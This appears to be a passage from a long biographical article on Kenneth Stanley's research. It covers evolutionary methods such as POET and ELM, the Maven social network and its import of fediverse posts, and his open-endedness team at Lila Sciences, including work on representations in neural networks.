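Here θ is the parent's list of weights, ε is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and σ sets the size of the change. The program kept the best network unchanged. Because a computer can regenerate "random" numbers from a short starting value, or seed, the program could store each network as a list of seeds instead of millions of weights. This compressed the final Atari networks at least 8,000-fold.

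Such and colleagues compared the results on 13 games with published scores for three other methods. Two of these use gradients. DQN learns to predict the future reward from each possible action, and A3C adjusts a network to make rewarded actions more likely. The third, evolution strategies (ES), tries many slightly altered copies of one network and moves its weights towards the better copies, which approximates a gradient. The table gives five games chosen to show the range of results.

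| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

A3C had the best score on four of the 13 games, and each of the others had the best score on three. The genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, while DQN took seven to ten days. But the genetic algorithm needed a billion frames of play, compared with 200 million for DQN.

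The experiment shows that a network of this size can be trained without gradients. It is much weaker evidence that evolution is as good as gradient methods in general. Such and colleagues called the comparisons preliminary because they had only five runs per game. They also used the original DQN instead of its improved successors. Random search, which generates networks and keeps the best, beat DQN on three games and A3C on six. Some of these games were evidently easier than their reputation suggested, so a good score on them is weaker evidence of a method's quality.

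On a harder control task, teaching a simulated humanoid to walk, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times longer than ES and did slightly worse. Its clearest advantage was that researchers could add older evolutionary techniques to it directly. In a version of the hard maze shown to the network as an image, novelty search found the exit, while the reward-seeking genetic algorithm, ES, DQN and a close variant of A3C all failed. None of the methods that failed had an added method for encouraging exploration, which might have helped.

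### POET: inventing the problems too

The maze still had a fixed layout. Jonathan Brant and Stanley had tried to remove that limit in 2017 by evolving mazes alongside the robots that solve them. A maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it, and a robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze. The mazes grew more complex, but nothing pushed a robot to improve once it had succeeded, and the system rejected any maze that no robot could solve immediately.

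Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, added training. Rui Wang was the lead author, and Clune and Stanley were joint senior authors. POET keeps a collection of obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutate the courses.** When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can copy the course and randomly change its obstacles, for example by widening the gaps, raising the stumps or roughening the ground.
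2. **Filter the new courses.** POET tests a walker on each new course and admits the course only if the score is between 50 and 300. A score of 20 means the course is too hard for now, and 320 means it is too easy. Among the rest, POET favours those least like earlier courses. When the collection is full, the oldest course drops out.
3. **Train the walkers.** ES improves each walker on its own course.
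4. **Transfer walkers between courses.** POET regularly tries the walkers on one another's courses, both as they are and after one step of training. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

A walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few points for tilting its body and using force, and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved if the walker reached the end with at least 230 points.

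The transfers produced unexpected improvements. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. POET moved a copy to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the original shuffling walker after the same amount of training. The stumps were a stepping stone to better walking on flat ground, although nobody would normally add obstacles to teach that.

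Wang and colleagues then took five difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one with ES. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the pass mark of 230. The walkers had typically learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. The score was deceptive because trying to jump a gap lowers it until the walker can land the jump.

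In a more demanding comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the new walkers on a curriculum, a sequence of courses that became steadily more like the target. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed on the harder ones. When they switched off transfer in POET itself, the algorithm solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

These results support Stanley's claim that the route to a difficult skill can pass through unrelated problems. However, the comparison favours POET in two ways. The targets all came from courses POET had already solved, which excluded any that direct training could solve and POET could not. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target, which leaves out the training POET used on the run's many other branches. Those branches solved other courses, though, so counting all their training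 towards one target would also be unfair. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that POET cannot guarantee that it will reach any particular course chosen in advance.

### Enhanced POET

The first version of POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, and it compared courses using features its designers had chosen, such as the height of stumps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) addressed both limits. It generated landscapes with CPPNs, which computed the height of the ground at each horizontal position. As NEAT added units to the CPPNs, the ground could become more intricate without a preset list of obstacles.

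The new measure of novelty depends on which walkers do well on a course, not on what the course looks like. POET runs all its current and past walkers on the course, limits very high and very low scores, ranks the walkers, and converts the ranks to numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. The difference between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of converted ranks. Suppose three walkers get (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground and (−0.5, 0, 0.5) on a course with stumps. The distance is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A third course that looked strange but produced the same ranking as flat ground would be at distance 0 from it, and POET would treat the two as the same challenge.

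This partly answers the old objection that the designer of a novelty search has to decide which differences matter. But on the original obstacles, the general measure needed about 82% more training than the hand-made one to reach the same variety and difficulty. A stricter test for transfers offset some of this increase, cutting training by about a fifth when Wang and colleagues tested it separately.

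They also proposed measuring progress by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every walker so far and that POET eventually solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, while the enhanced version's was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Direct training and training on gradually harder terrain again failed to match POET on courses from the middle and end of its runs, this time with PPO, a standard gradient method, as well as ES.

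Even so, 60,000 rounds took only about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues called the algorithm "arguably unbounded", but they described the world of obstacle courses as finite and expected the walker to eventually run out of new terrain it could physically cross. Enhanced POET therefore delayed the exhaustion that the 2017 essay described, but did not show that a program could avoid it.

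Stanley also co-authored the Go-Explore paper, published in *Nature* in 2021. Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations reached in a game and returns to them to explore further. It greatly improved scores on two Atari games with very rare rewards.

### OpenAI and programs that evolve programs

In 2020 Stanley left Uber and UCF for OpenAI, where he led a team on open-endedness (Lila Sciences, *Kenneth Stanley, PhD*). Clune also led a research team there from 2020 to 2022 (*Jeff Clune CV*). The main paper from Stanley's team was *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which used language models to improve the mutation step in evolution.

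Researchers had long tried to evolve computer programs, but a random change to working code usually breaks it. Human programmers make several connected changes at once, with a purpose in mind. Lehman and colleagues imitated this with a "diff model", a language model trained on code changes from the website GitHub and the programmers' short descriptions of them. Given a program and a description such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model proposes an edit. The method, called ELM, uses these edits as mutations.

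In a first test, they put up to five bugs into a short program and tried to repair it with a single mutation. Random mutation never fixed all five bugs in 100,000 attempts, but the diff model could. The test suits a language model because four of the bugs were misnamed variables, which are easy to spot after training on ordinary code. Still, it shows that the model can make several connected changes at once.

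The main experiment evolved Python programs that build robots for Sodarace, a simulation in which two-dimensional creatures made of weights and springs move across the ground. MAP-Elites stored the results in a grid of 1,728 cells, with 12 divisions each for height, width and mass. At each step the system took a program from the grid, had the diff model edit it, ran the new program, and measured how far its robot travelled on flat ground. The system kept the new program if its robot's cell was empty or held a slower robot.

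Each run started from one simple hand-written program and tested about a million edits. Most runs filled nearly the whole grid. The original diff model had not been trained on any Sodarace programs. Lehman and colleagues then trained it further on the edits accepted into the grid, which made its later suggestions more likely to work. Nine runs with the improved model produced 280,000 programs whose robots each travelled at least half as far as the best of their kind.

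The team used this collection to train other language models to write Sodarace programs. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to teach the models to design a robot for a given terrain. The resulting models produced different robots for a tunnel, bumpy ground, and walls on the left or right. Some of the reinforcement learning runs failed, and the robots were not always much better than the best of 1,024 samples from the earlier stages.

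Lehman and colleagues' larger aim was a shared world that never ran out of new problems. They suggested that AI systems could keep changing such a world by inventing things in response to their surroundings. Their example was human invention, in which doors made keys useful and keys made lock picks useful. The 2017 essay had given a similar example from nature, in which trees made giraffes possible. Sodarace tested only the first part of this idea. Its models designed robots for terrains that people had chosen, and the robots did not change the terrain or create a need for further inventions.

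### Later systems and the departure from OpenAI

The mutation method was easier to reuse than the larger theory. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) evolved Sodarace programs by showing ordinary code models several existing programs and asking for another, so the models needed no special training on edits. According to the survey *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), MarioGPT applied a similar approach to *Super Mario Bros* levels. *GAVEL* (2024) evolves the rules of games by deleting part of a game's code and having a language model fill the gap. One drawback is that a model that has learned this task perfectly will restore the original code.

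Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also combine language models with evolutionary search over programs. *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026), a more recent variation, trains a model to make small, medium or large changes to a plain-language description of a program's behaviour and then turn the description into code. The model edits the description instead of the code because the size of a code edit is a poor guide to its effect. Changing one line can alter almost everything a program does.

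Stanley left OpenAI in 2022. The June paper still listed him there, but by the time he appeared on the SuperDataScience podcast episode *Open-Ended A.I.*, he had left and was deciding what to do next.

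## Maven and Lila Sciences, 2022 to December 2026

Stanley next applied his argument against objectives to social media. He founded the network Maven with Jimmy Secretan, his collaborator on Picbreeder, and the entrepreneur Blas Moros. Stanley was chief executive, Secretan ran the technology and Moros ran operations, according to ETCentric's *New Social Network Maven Favors Serendipity Over Followers*. The company first raised money in 2023, announced the network in January 2024 and launched it publicly in May.

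### A network without likes

Maven had no likes and no follower counts. When someone wrote a post, software worked out its topics, tagged it and showed it to people interested in those topics. A post about training for a marathon on a vegan diet, for example, might get tags for running and nutrition. A runner would see it because of the first tag, notice the second, and perhaps start following nutrition as well. Users could limit their feed to topics they had chosen or let the software add others it expected them to enjoy, according to ZDNET's *Anxiety-free social media?*

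On most social networks, likes and followers work much like a fitness function, because they help determine which posts spread and people learn to write whatever scores well. Maven omitted both so that users would come across things they had not been looking for. "Serendipity is the opposite of finding something through objectives," Stanley told TechCrunch. But the software still had to determine what a post was about and who might find it interesting. The designer of a novelty search similarly has to decide which differences count.

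Secretan said that insults and clever one-liners brought people little reward on Maven, and that the company had not seen widespread abuse. That is weak evidence for the design, because ZDNET found few users and little activity on the site. Ev Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, was the lead investor, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also invested.

### The imported posts

In June 2024 Maven angered many users of the fediverse, a group of independently run social networks, the best known of which is Mastodon, that exchange posts through shared technical standards. We Distribute's *Maven Imported 1.12 Million Fediverse Posts (Updated)* reported that Liaizon Wakest had discovered Maven was copying fediverse posts without asking anyone. Maven had also taken in posts from the social network Bluesky that reached the fediverse through a bridge. Its software seemed to be analysing and tagging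 all of them. The copies did not link to the originals or show that their writers were not Maven users, according to the newsletter *Last Week in Fediverse*.

Secretan confirmed the import. He said Maven was running limited tests of mixing Mastodon posts into its feed and hoped to connect its users to a larger audience. He also said that replies from Maven should generally have reached the original writers, but We Distribute found that the live connection seemed to work in only one direction. After the complaints, Secretan paused the project and announced that Maven was deleting everything it had imported. He said the strength of the reaction had surprised him, because he thought interaction between different systems was the whole point of the fediverse.

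One reader defended Maven in the comments on the article, pointing out that search engines also copy and label public posts. We Distribute mainly criticized Maven for telling nobody about its plans and giving people no way to opt in or out.

We Distribute later retracted a more serious, false report that private Mastodon messages were appearing on Maven. A user had accidentally published a message, then deleted it and sent it again privately. Maven had picked up a copy of the public version that another server had never deleted. *Last Week in Fediverse* noted that posts spreading the rumour got far more engagement than the corrections.

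Stanley resigned in August 2024, saying that Maven had not grown as much as investors wanted before they put in more money. It had been open to the public for only about three months, too short a time to show whether many people would come to prefer a network without popularity scores on posts.

### A team inside an automated laboratory

In 2025 Stanley joined Lila Sciences as senior vice president of open-endedness. Lila grew out of Flagship Pioneering, the biotechnology investor that also created Moderna, and had raised $200 million in seed funding by May 2025, when Tech Brew published *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box*. Lila wants to build "scientific superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across the sciences and carries out research by itself. In its laboratories, a model proposes a hypothesis, robots run the experiment, and the model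 uses the result to decide what to test next.

Andy Beam, Lila's chief technology officer for AI research, told Tech Brew that a language model trained on every scientific paper could suggest interesting hypotheses, but most would be false. Beam thought a model had to do experiments to learn science. Beam said the laboratories had made new molecules that were better than the previous best, though the article gives no measurements.

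Lila Sciences' own *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) is the main account of Stanley's team. It reports that the chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, won Stanley over by offering him a team for fundamental research on open-endedness and the chance to work alongside scientists and robots in physical laboratories.

In a podcast recorded after he joined, Lux Capital's *The future of science in an age of spending cuts*, Stanley explained why such offers are unusual. Universities give researchers freedom, he said, but professors spend a lot of time asking for money. Companies have more money and computing power, but when times get harder they press their research groups to show how the work will pay. Even a company that promises freedom can undermine it through bonuses and promotions, because people respond to what it rewards.

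By September 2026 the team had nine people, including Stanley. Joel Lehman was one of his first hires, and David D'Ambrosio came from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on robotics. Joel Simon had created Artbreeder, a successor to Picbreeder that gained millions of users. Thomas Sheppard, two years out of college, had used his free time to run experiments based on one of Stanley's papers and had written to its authors. Stanley says he always wants someone with "fresh eyes" on the team.

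Some of their work combines language models with older methods from open-endedness research. Simon, for instance, designs software that can record the ideas a model has already suggested and prompt it for different ones. The team also contributes to a search for new mRNA treatments and to a project on quantum dots, crystals useful in electronics. Lila Sciences reports no results from either project, so there is no public evidence yet that open-ended methods have improved them.

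D'Ambrosio said that "having a grounded goal helps you focus the research", which seems to contradict the 2015 book. Stanley answered this in the podcast by distinguishing objectives from constraints. An AI laboratory can rule out finger painting without telling its researchers what they must discover, and a search with no constraints is random. By this standard, working on mRNA is a constraint. But a medicine has to treat a particular disease, so the team's discoveries will eventually have to meet an objective too.

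### Two networks, one skull

Alongside this applied work, Stanley returned to the Picbreeder images in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), written with Clune, Lehman and the lead author, Akarsh Kumar of MIT. They asked whether a network that performs well must also be well organised inside. They compared networks that Picbreeder users had bred with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

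To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote each evolved network as a conventional layered one that performs exactly the same calculation. This was necessary because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train the skull network's original, sparser wiring. They then took a second network with the same layers, gave it random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

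These networks are unusually easy to inspect because each hidden unit gives a value for every pixel, so a program can draw the unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are an irregular patchwork, and left-right symmetry appears only in the final output.

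Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture.

| Picture | Examples from the evolved network | Typical result in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | The mouth opens, or one eye winks | The skull distorts without any clear pattern |
| Butterfly | The shape changes and the wings still match | The symmetry often breaks |
| Apple | The stem swings round the top of the apple | Body, stem and colour often change together |

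They call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation. "Unified" means the network stores a regularity such as symmetry once and reuses it, and "factored" means it keeps independent features separate. The opposite is a fractured entangled representation, in which a network handles the same idea in several disconnected places and changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce the second kind, which may limit how well large AI models generalise, create and keep learning.

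They attribute the difference mainly to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so the skull inherited a single mechanism for both sides. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, with nothing to favor finding symmetry first. NEAT starts with small networks, which may have helped, but that can't be the whole explanation, because when Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images in 2011, the networks that succeeded were bloated as well.

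The evidence that the networks differ is convincing. Kumar and colleagues found the same disorder in trained networks whose hidden units all used max(0, x), a standard choice in deep learning. The disorder remained when they looked at combinations of units instead of single ones. They chose which weight changes to illustrate, but published all of them.

The explanation is less secure. On Picbreeder, networks that mutated in appealing ways had more descendants, whereas gradient descent optimized only for an accurate picture. Changing single weights therefore tests a trait that Picbreeder had been selecting for all along. The result supports the idea that how a network develops affects how it can change later, but it doesn't show that the lack of an objective caused the difference.

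### From skulls to language models

Each of these networks produces a single picture. Kumar and colleagues treat that picture as a small-scale analogue of everything a language model can do, because it shows the network's response to every possible input. But a language model learns from vast numbers of examples, and they acknowledge that more data might lead a network to learn symmetry and represent the two halves of its picture together. They also note that the different architecture of large models might make the problem better or worse.

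Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models consists mostly of cases where a model could do one version of a task but not another. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials. When the items were three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine every time. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list, but not the words in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues took these failures as signs that the models had learned separate procedures for what should be one skill.

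Other explanations are possible. The instruction in the sentence task, for example, conflicts with the model's strong tendency to write grammatical English. GPT-4 also solved the animal problem every time. Kumar and colleagues replied that a correct answer doesn't prove good organisation, since the trained skull looks perfect too. This is true, but it means that good performance can never refute the hypothesis. Only studies of a model's internal workings can settle it. Earlier studies of this kind gave them some support, finding that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one general method.

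*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (June 2026) qualified the claim about gradient descent. It found that the method can produce well-organised networks of this kind, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. The study left out transformers, the type of network behind language models, because nobody yet knows what a well-organised solution would look like in one.

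### Two papers from November 2026

In September, Lila said the team would release a set of papers that autumn and a white paper on four subjects: generating ideas, judging how interesting they are, studying how models represent them, and automating the whole research cycle. In November, members of the team published two papers on how models represent ideas.

The first dealt with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge when it learns something new. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, proposed that poor internal organisation causes much of this loss. Their simplest example is the V-shaped function y = |x|. A network built by hand can compute it as

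y = k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

with k = 1. Suppose that further training uses only positive values of x and asks for a slope of 1.2. If the training changes only k, the left side of the V becomes steeper as well, although the network has seen no examples from it. Training the slope back to 1 restores both sides. In an ordinary trained network, the weights that shape the right side also affect the left in irregular ways, and no examples from the left are there to correct the errors.

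Lehman and Stanley repeated this back-and-forth training many times and measured the error on the untouched side. They did the same with Picbreeder images, training on only part of each picture. In both cases the well-organised networks forgot substantially less. However, too large a change, or one that breaks the symmetry, can destroy the organisation and bring back the forgetting. The well-organised networks in the main comparisons came from hand design or from Picbreeder, and neither is a practical way to make a large model.

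The second paper offered a more general method. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a helper network, which they named a unified factored organizer, or UFO. The helper learns to compress the activity of the main network's units and then reconstruct it. The main network has to do its task and also keep its activity easy to reconstruct. In outline, training minimises

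total loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much the second part counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones, so the added term favours them. A network trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more orderly units than one trained without the helper.

For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to zero at 97. Here 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. Networks often memorise the training problems quickly and learn to solve unseen ones only much later, a delay researchers call grokking. In one run without the helper, the transformer fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve at least 99% of the unseen ones. Comparing medians over eight runs, the best version with the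 helper reached that level in about a twelfth of the steps needed without it. Both versions used weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small and is already known to speed up grokking. The comparison counts only the transformer's training steps, not the computation used to train the helper.

This is the best evidence so far that the ideas in the 2025 paper can improve learning as well as describe it, though modular division is a tiny, perfectly regular problem. It also weakens Kumar and colleagues' suggestion in that paper that good organisation might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, because Sheppard and colleagues got some of the benefit by giving gradient descent a second objective. But Kumar and colleagues also warned that compression alone isn't enough, because the most compact description of a skull might have no separate control for opening its mouth. Faster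 grokking doesn't show that the helper produces such separate controls. Sheppard and colleagues suggest trying the method next on language models, among other things.

### Can language models have ideas?

Stanley's public remarks on AI in these years mostly concern the same gap between performance and creativity. He told Tech Brew in May 2025 that creativity was "not something that happens reliably right now" in AI. He considers it necessary for general intelligence, and said that without genuine creativity "you're not at the human level, no matter what else you can do". He also distinguished creativity from reasoning, saying that a reasoning model solves the problem it is given, whereas a scientist first has to decide which problem is worth studying.

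In the Lux Capital podcast, Stanley applied his theory of deception to the AI industry. He said the leading laboratories had once backed several approaches, but the success of language models had drawn nearly all the resources into one. He accepted that the success was real and the investment rational, but worried that rising benchmark scores could lead the field to a point from which no small step brings further improvement. Getting past that point might mean going back a little way, though not starting again. He declined to name the alternative because he argues that nobody can know it in advance. This is consistent with his work on search, but it makes his warning hard to test, since steady progress doesn't rule out a later dead end.

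An undated Lila Sciences job advertisement, *Machine Learning Scientist, Open-Endedness (Level Flexible)*, states the criticism more strongly, crediting current models with only "derivative creativity". The 2025 representation paper ended with an analogy in which two students both do perfectly in a mathematics olympiad, but only one goes on to discover anything new. Kumar and colleagues expected poor internal organisation to do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data to learn from.

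AI systems then solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. These discoveries are strong evidence against the view that language models can only produce variations on what people already know. Either the models are better organised internally than Kumar and colleagues feared, or disorder hinders discovery less than they thought. Mathematics has an advantage over most sciences, though, because a computer can check a proof, while a hypothesis about a new material has to be tested in a laboratory.

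These results do less to undermine Stanley's narrower claim about choosing what to study. Mathematicians had posed the famous problems long before AI solved them, and already considered them important. A stronger test would be whether AI systems can raise questions of their own that mathematicians think worth pursuing.
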